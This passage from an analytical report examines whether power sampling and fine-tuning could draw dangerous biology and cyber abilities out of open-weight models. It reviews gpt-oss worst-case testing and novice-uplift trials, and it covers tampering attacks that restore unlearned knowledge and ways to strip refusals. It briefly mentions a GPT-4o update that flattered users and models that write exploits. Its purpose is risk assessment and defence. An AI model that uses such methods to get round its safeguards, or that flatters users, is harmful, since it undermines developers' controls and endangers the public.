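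The power distribution's bias towards short outputs could also hurt performance more on dangerous tasks than in mathematics, because dangerous tasks require more persistence. A power sampler may favour outputs in which an agent stops early and guesses over those in which it keeps working.

Letting agents work for longer has a much better record. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no particular skill from the person running the model.

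Better models made at least as much difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the network attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial system, even the newest models averaged no more than 1.4 of the seven steps. As in AISI's other hacking tests, the gains came from longer runs by post-trained models, so they provide little evidence about sharpening a base model.

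### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The closest direct evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025). Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, they tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They tested the model on biology and cybersecurity and tried several ways to improve its performance, including extra sampling but not power sampling.

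The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker can't afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of additional training. To simulate the attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and ran it at its highest reasoning setting.

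They compared the results with o3's, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" capability level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, to use a web browser and to do better on biology tasks. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On one long-form test about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

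The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests that OpenAI ran, and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Power sampling offers a base model neither kind of gain, because a base model has no trained refusals to remove and power sampling, unlike a browser, doesn't bring in information from outside the weights.

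The researchers also tried majority voting, which gave no improvement on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Voting helps when a model is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes, so the result suggests that the model's remaining errors were mostly consistent. Sharpening would probably not have corrected those errors either. This isn't certain, because power sampling compares whole chains of reasoning, and the most likely chain can lead to an answer other than the most common one.

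#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On a held-out set of professional-level challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. On five simulated networks that required longer attacks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints.

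Training had less to fix here, because the original model never refused and the browser was of little use. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in agentic work, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools, and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Power sampling seems unlikely to correct these habits, because it favours likely outputs and the habits are already likely.

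The researchers then tried to elicit more from the model without further reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful attempts. They also had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best one, which is fairly similar to the simpler alternatives to power sampling. They report that none of the additional methods added more than four percentage points or would have raised the model to o3's level.

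Finally, they estimated how far repeated attempts could take it. They fitted this curve to the results:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^c)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *c* describes how much attempts resemble each other. Attempts are independent when *c* is 1. If *c* is 0.5, 100 attempts help only as much as 10 independent ones, because the model keeps failing in the same ways. On this basis, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

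The estimate extrapolates well beyond the attempts the researchers made, so the exact number means little. Its rough size is still informative, because some methods that use less compute can't do better than repeated attempts with a perfect checker. For example, generating 16 attempts and keeping the most likely one can't solve a challenge that all 16 got wrong. Karan and Du's sampler isn't limited in quite the same way, since it can improve an attempt by rewriting part of it, but it would have to restore the whole environment each time.

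Whether 367 attempts are feasible depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced group could make that many while searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own computers, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's system could not.

#### How far the study settles the question

The study is good evidence that extra sampling did not reveal much hidden dangerous capability in gpt-oss, but it does not settle whether sampling would do so in a base model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left little for later sampling to add, and the researchers did not expect further training to change its general abilities dramatically. A base model might gain more, though it would start from a lower level and would probably be much worse at using tools.

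Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed some of what the model could do, because their training data was fairly small and patchy and the software around the model was basic. They note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning, so more pretraining might have achieved more than their reinforcement learning did.

The cybersecurity results are also out of date, because newer models make much better use of extra computation. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that if AISI removed its limit on tokens, models would succeed so often on its shorter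 hacking tasks that it could no longer reliably estimate how long a task they can handle. A gain of only a few points in a 2025 model therefore doesn't show that extra computation adds little in cybersecurity.

### From test scores to help in a laboratory

Even if power sampling raised a model's score on a biology test, it would be unclear how much more the model could help someone trying to do laboratory work. By early 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That result did not show whether a beginner could use o3 to succeed in a laboratory.

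*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. All of them had access to the internet, and half also had access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus.

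The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

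These figures don't rule out a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A modest benefit fits the data best, and a very large one looks unlikely for those models and users.

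Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them. This is a separate elicitation gap, between what a model can do and what a particular person can get it to do, and a better sampler would not close it.

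Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although much laboratory troubleshooting is visual. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kind of work.

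The third premise could still hold. Better sampling might have made the 2025 models more reliable if they sometimes gave the right advice and sometimes the wrong advice, but if they kept making the same mistake, it would have made that mistake more common. The improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found came from newer models, so it can't show which was true of the 2025 models.

Even accurate knowledge does not translate directly into usable help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and found only weak to moderate links between a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to misuse and the practical usefulness of its harmful answers. A few extra points on a knowledge test would therefore be a poor guide to how much more a model could help an attacker.

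Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, people are getting better at using them, and a determined group could add specialised tools. The participants also had no control over sampling, because they used ordinary chat products. Someone running an open-weight model could control sampling and retrain the model.

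## Risk estimates for models released with open weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if a risk estimate turns out to be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published. People were downloading it over three million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall the copies.

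The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate what a capable user could get from the weights for as long as copies exist, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, Karan and Du ran power sampling on Qwen models that Alibaba had already published. If it had revealed a dangerous ability, Alibaba could not have taken the models back. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for cases where simple changes take a model well beyond its advertised performance, and say that researchers do not yet understand them well for open-weight models.

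### Three things to test

The model as shipped is the version the developer wants people to use, after all post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models, describes, for example, testing this version on 88 safety tasks in ordinary conversation, with another language model grading the answers, and on 311 tasks for agents. The agent tasks include malicious requests and attempts to hijack the agent through text it reads while working. Tests like these mainly measure propensity, so they help predict what happens when people run the model unchanged.

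Some developers publish a base checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before post-training, alongside the finished model. The checkpoint needs its own test because post-training may have suppressed some of the base model's abilities while improving others.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should assess the worst case after modification, meaning the best performance anyone could get by changing the weights, rather than the model as released. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. In practice, developers estimate the worst case by attacking their own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

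*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would make such omissions visible. Developers would state whether they had confirmed by testing that fine-tuning can bypass the model's safeguards, and how much effort this takes.

### Whether testing a fine-tuned model is enough

The argument for raising risk estimates is that people can use power sampling without training data or skill in training models, so more people could reach a given level of performance than a developer would expect from ordinary tests.

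The opposing argument is that people with the weights can already fine-tune them. If the developer has fine-tuned the model as a determined attacker would and based its risk estimate on the result, a better sampler for the original weights does not change that estimate.

The best evidence for the opposing argument comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows results for three of the methods on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

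| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but changing the model itself recovered nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance resisted these attacks better, but it lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1.

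Power sampling would probably not have recovered this knowledge, because a model that scores no better than guessing no longer gives right answers higher probability than wrong ones.

Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with the strongest prompt attack on each of 65 unlearned models. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well on 64 of them. When AISI supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. A developer who tests fine-tuned versions is therefore likely to cover most of what prompting could achieve, at least for models like these. The study used one family of small models and did not test different samplers.

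Simulated tampering gives another lower bound on what people could extract, not the tighter upper bound that Tse and colleagues describe, because a more skilled attacker might find a better method. Casper and colleagues list several reasons to expect this. Results depend on the fine-tuning settings and data, and safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another.

The purpose of the fine-tuning also matters. A few steps of fine-tuning on biology papers can restore suppressed knowledge but are unlikely to teach a base model to reason better. If a developer tests only this kind of fine-tuning, power sampling might still exceed the developer's worst-case score on problems that require reasoning. The remaining elicitation gap is the power-sampling score minus the best score the developer measured, or zero if the developer's score is higher. The MATH500 results discussed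 earlier show how much this gap depends on which methods the developer tried. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with each column adding a method to the one before.

| Base model | Naive sampling only | Low temperature added | Reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 5.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | not measured | 2.5 | 0 |

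The figures come from Karan and Du for the first model, Ji and colleagues' faster sampler for the second, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues for the third. They concern mathematics, and the gain on dangerous tasks may be smaller, but the same pattern should hold wherever power sampling works. The gap is largest when a developer publishes a base checkpoint after testing it only with naive sampling. Changing the temperature can close much of the gap, and reinforcement learning that outperforms the sampler closes the rest.

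### Who gains most from power sampling

Whether power sampling changes the risk depends on what else the person with the weights could do. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who don't modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine; professional engineering teams; and well-resourced groups comparable to the original developer.

#### People with little skill

The argument for raising risk estimates is right that if someone adds power sampling to a popular program for running models, ordinary users could need no more skill to use it than to change the temperature. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. DeepSeek lists its V4-Flash-Base model at 284 billion weights, stored mostly at about one byte each, so the weights alone take up far more memory than a home computer has.

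An easier option for these users is to download a model whose safeguards have already been disabled. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to do this. If the download is based on a post-trained model, it will usually be more useful than a base model with a better sampler, and it answers without the extra computation.

Tse and colleagues warn against considering each group separately. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. A developer's risk estimate for unskilled users therefore has to include what skilled people might share with them, which strengthens the argument for testing the fine-tuned worst case.

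#### Skilled people with little computing power

Power sampling matters most for someone who can write or adapt a sampler but can't afford a large training run. They can do light fine-tuning, for example with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but reinforcement learning for reasoning is much more demanding.

The sampler's main advantage here is that it needs no data. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of light fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but they consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data is a serious obstacle. If it is, power sampling gives this group something they could not easily get otherwise, though it uses perhaps nine to 40 times as many tokens per answer. If good data is easy to find, fine-tuning will often be the better choice.

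Even for this group, a base checkpoint adds much less if the developer has also published the finished model, because the group could remove that model's refusals and use the reasoning ability it already has. The base checkpoint is the better starting point mainly when post-training has suppressed something they want, or when there is no finished version.

#### Well-resourced groups

For a group that can run its own reinforcement learning, the opposing argument is mostly right. Training can get more out of the model than a sampler on every kind of task where the group has data and a way to check answers, and Ji and colleagues gained only one point by sampling from an already trained model. The developer's test covers this group only if the developer trained the model about as well as the group could. A test based on a week of fine-tuning by a small team doesn't cover an attacker with specialist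 data and a large computing budget.

Power sampling could still be worth adding to the developer's tests as a check on the fine-tuning used to estimate the worst case. If the original base model with power sampling outscores the fine-tuned model on a dangerous task, the fine-tuning was too weak.

### Which developers published base checkpoints in 2026

At least two developers published base checkpoints in 2026. One of them, DeepSeek, offers V4-Flash-Base for download in the same collection as the finished V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, compares its base models with their predecessor on knowledge, reasoning, coding and long texts. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, V4-Flash-Base scored 44.7 and the larger V4-Pro-Base 51.5, up from 40.2 for V3.2-Base. The prompt for that test included a worked example, which is already better elicitation than a plain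 question. But these benchmarks measure general ability, and good results on them don't show how much a base model could help with a weapon or an attack.

OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B on 2 December. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the consortium published the base model with earlier checkpoints, training logs, code and evaluations. Someone who wants to use Prelude for difficult problems has to improve the base model, so power sampling is more relevant to Prelude than to V4-Flash. However, Prelude has only about nine billion weights, and far stronger models can be downloaded.

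Many of the year's prominent open-weight releases were finished models rather than base models. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as a reasoning model for software development and business tasks, and said customers could adapt it with their own data. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, after three weeks of extra training. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this training improved the model's coding and cyber defence scores. For models like these, how dangerous the model could become after modification matters more to a risk estimate than the choice of sampler.

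The Chinese company Moonshot AI took the unusual step of measuring how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reducing that ability before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model differs from the earlier Kimi K3 mainly in its post-training, so the reduction probably happened there. If so, Che and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning might reverse it. Fine-tuning would be unnecessary if a base checkpoint from before the reduction were released, and testing only the finished model would be most misleading for that kind of release.

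Developers can also give themselves more time to test by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, but before then a developer can cancel or change the release if testers find a stronger way to elicit dangerous abilities.

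### Knowledge the model never learned

A base checkpoint usually has no safety tuning or unlearning, because developers usually apply these after pretraining. A developer can still protect the checkpoint by controlling what it learns during pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on papers about hazardous biology. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. A more selective version passed some of them to a small language model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

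The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the model all the options. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards.

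A sampler is a much weaker attack on such a model, because it doesn't supply the missing text. Suppose the model has never read which of four reagents a procedure needs. If it gives each a probability of 25%, sharpening changes nothing. If it slightly prefers one reagent because its name sounds familiar, sharpening makes the model choose that reagent consistently, but accuracy averaged over many such questions stays at about 25%.

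Sharpening might still help the model work out an answer from the general biology it did learn. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved as harmless. Filtering is likely to give less protection the more a task depends on reasoning from common knowledge.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages. Power sampling might make a model better at reasoning about such documents, but a user would first have to find them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can do that may not need much help from the model.

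The method has so far worked best for knowledge in well-defined scientific fields. Casper and colleagues point out that it may be harder in cybersecurity, where attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. They also cite the gpt-oss study as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that results may depend on details that developers rarely publish. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and far from the state of the art, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to the largest models.

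### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the harm that people could cause with a model's weights. Marginal risk is how much the release adds to the harm they could already cause with search engines, closed models and other open-weight models. A model may have high absolute risk but low marginal risk if equally capable models are already available for download.

Better elicitation can raise a new model's absolute score without increasing its advantage over older models, because it also works on those models. Suppose a new base model scores 40% on a test of a dangerous ability with ordinary sampling, and the best existing model scores 35%. If power sampling raises these scores to 50% and 46%, the new model's score rises by ten points, but its advantage falls from five points to four.

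Uneven testing can distort the comparison in either direction. If the developer used power sampling only on the new model, that model would appear 15 points better than the old one. If the developer used it only on the old model, the new model would appear six points worse.

The lag between open-weight and closed models indicates how long the most advanced abilities have been available in some form. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since closed models first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. An Epoch AI analysis published in October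 found a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

These figures are for finished models. A base checkpoint with power sampling would probably be further behind the best closed models, which have had extensive reinforcement learning and can use much larger token budgets.

A short lag behind closed models does not by itself make a release safe. A closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can do this for a model running on someone else's computer. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level could therefore add considerable risk even if closed models reached that level months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 recently turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates.

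Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide cumulative change. If five successive releases each improve on the last by three points, each step looks small, but the total gain is 15 points. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change. A new sampler is a good reason for such a review, since it could raise the capabilities of every base model already released without anyone publishing new weights.

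## Whether safety tuning adds new abilities

Power sampling can match some reinforcement-learned models without any training, which might suggest that post-training in general adds no new abilities. That idea combines three claims about different kinds of training:

- Refusal training adds no abilities.
- Instruction tuning mostly changes a model's style and format.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning only makes existing abilities more reliable.

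Karan and Du's experiments bear directly on the claim about reasoning, because they compare a sampler with reinforcement learning on the same base models. They are weak evidence about instruction tuning. One of their tests measured general helpfulness, but a better sampler gives a base model no information about whether to answer a question or continue with more questions. The experiments provide almost no evidence about refusals, because base models have not learned to refuse and the tests did not measure refusals. Running a power sampler on a safety-tuned model would probably make refusals more common, since a short, standard refusal tends to be a very likely output.

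### Refusal training

Examples that teach a model to refuse contain refusals, not technical instructions, so a model can learn little biology or hacking from them. This is hard to test directly because developers tend to train models to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the GPT-4 base model and to a version further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially change the base model's capability.

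The average combines gains on some exams with losses on others. Scores rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics and from 72.5% to 66.2% on art history. These exams are short, so some of the changes are probably noise.

The comparison also covers only questions where a base model is at little disadvantage. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Exam questions don't call for refusals, either. The result therefore suggests that RLHF left GPT-4's exam knowledge roughly unchanged, but doesn't show how the two versions would have compared on a test about weapons. It is also weak evidence about newer models, whose post-training includes far more reinforcement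 learning for reasoning.

### Instruction tuning and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim about style goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment (here, training a model to act as an assistant) teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough, so *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 prompts on many subjects, with responses all in the style of a helpful assistant. This produced a good assistant.

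In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for what tuning had changed by having a chat model write an answer and checking how highly its base model ranked each token. For a Llama 2 model, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words that organise an answer, such as "However" and "Here", or that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

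These percentages may understate the difference between the models. The base model ranked each token after reading everything the chat model had written so far, including the opening that turned the text into an answer. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of a reasoning gain by taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour from base models without training them, using a prompt with general instructions and three examples of well-written answers. On 1,000 varied requests, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the developers' tuned versions.

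Later tests found limits to this. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) used the same prompt with models ranging from Llama-2-7B to the GPT-4 base model. In the second turn of a conversation, the prompted base models did significantly worse than instruction-tuned ones, possibly because the prompt contained only single-turn examples. The researchers also found that a base model could follow instructions without the prompt, given suitable decoding settings. This is one reason to think sampling methods are relevant to the claim about style.

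*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured style and reasoning separately in models fine-tuned on mathematics and on questions that require several facts. Style and format stopped improving much after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. The models could also learn facts that were newer than their pretraining data. The hypothesis therefore seems right about style, but too strong if it means that fine-tuning cannot teach a model anything else.

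#### Measuring how much a model still has to learn

The disagreement arises partly because words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part, and found that this part mainly restyled answers, for example by making them more step-by-step. But restyling sometimes made the answers more accurate too, so style and ability are hard to separate.

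Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a more exact measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. The program includes whatever the model needs besides its weights, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, and the lengths they report are upper bounds.

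On GSM8K, the set of simpler math problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. This strongly supports the view that a small amount of information can greatly improve a model's performance.

In the same study, post-training made good performance much easier to reach. The Olmo3-7B base model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version gained little beyond about 1.25 kilobytes. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach with another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, these results don't fit the idea that post-training only changes the format.

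### What repeated sampling shows about reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the claim about reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They sampled up to 1,024 answers per question and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

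The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model with seven billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The researchers found similar patterns in programming and visual reasoning, although most of the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned.

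They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The table shows percentage scores on MATH500 and on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems.

| Version | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
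| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These figures are more mixed than the study's conclusion that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. After 150 training steps, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems when given 256 attempts at each. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers tried scored slightly higher than the base model. The loss became clear only with longer training, when the trained model's score on Omni-MATH was about five percentage points below the base model's.

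The base model's 34.5% on MATH500 also seems low, since Karan and Du got 62.8% from the same model at low temperature. Yue and colleagues note that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers without worked examples, so part of the 40-point gain from GRPO probably came from better formatting.

The study found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each had. The stronger model's answers can contain ways of reasoning that the base model would rarely or never find on its own. So even if reinforcement learning added no new abilities, other kinds of post-training could.

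#### Learning when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific version of the claim in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They suggest that a base model can already do things like check a result or set a subgoal, and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do them.

To test this, they ran a base model alongside its trained version. Where the two predicted different next tokens, they used the trained model's internal activity to identify the kind of reasoning step it was taking. They then added a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the base model's activity to push it towards that kind of step, while the base model still wrote the text.

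This recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained models on mathematics tests for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% for four distilled models. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the two models tested perform worse than the base model alone, so the effect depended on the particular vectors. Recovery was less complete for larger models on harder problems. On MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter base model went from 61.1% to 81.8%, while its trained version scored 95.8%.

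This supports the idea that much of what reinforcement learning uses is already in the base model. But, as with Zhang and colleagues' borrowed tokens, the method depends on the trained model throughout, and the researchers fitted the vectors to predict that model's tokens. Knowing when to use a skill may also be a large part of an ability, since a person who can carry out every step of a proof but never knows which step to try next cannot prove much.

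*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying models' internals. It finds that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs are likely, not how the model represents arithmetic errors.

### Why failed attempts don't prove an ability is absent

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts. Its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 77%, by the standard formula given in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 2%, at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A researcher could easily conclude that the training taught the model to solve a new kind of problem, when it only made a rare success 20 times as common.

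Successes can mislead too, since a high pass@k can reflect luck, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was valid, so guessing explains only some of the base model's successes.

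*Primitives and Paths* gives a real example of a misleading failure. Researchers taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit, then tested them on problems that combined the two. Gemma-3-1B could do each operation alone almost perfectly but failed all 9,600 attempts at the combined problems (64 attempts at each of 150 problems). After reinforcement learning, it solved 47.6% of the combined problems on the first attempt.

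This was possible because Gemma already had rare successes for the training to reinforce. According to the training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models had also failed every test attempt beforehand, and they still scored zero after the same training, so no one could have predicted from the initial test scores which model would learn.

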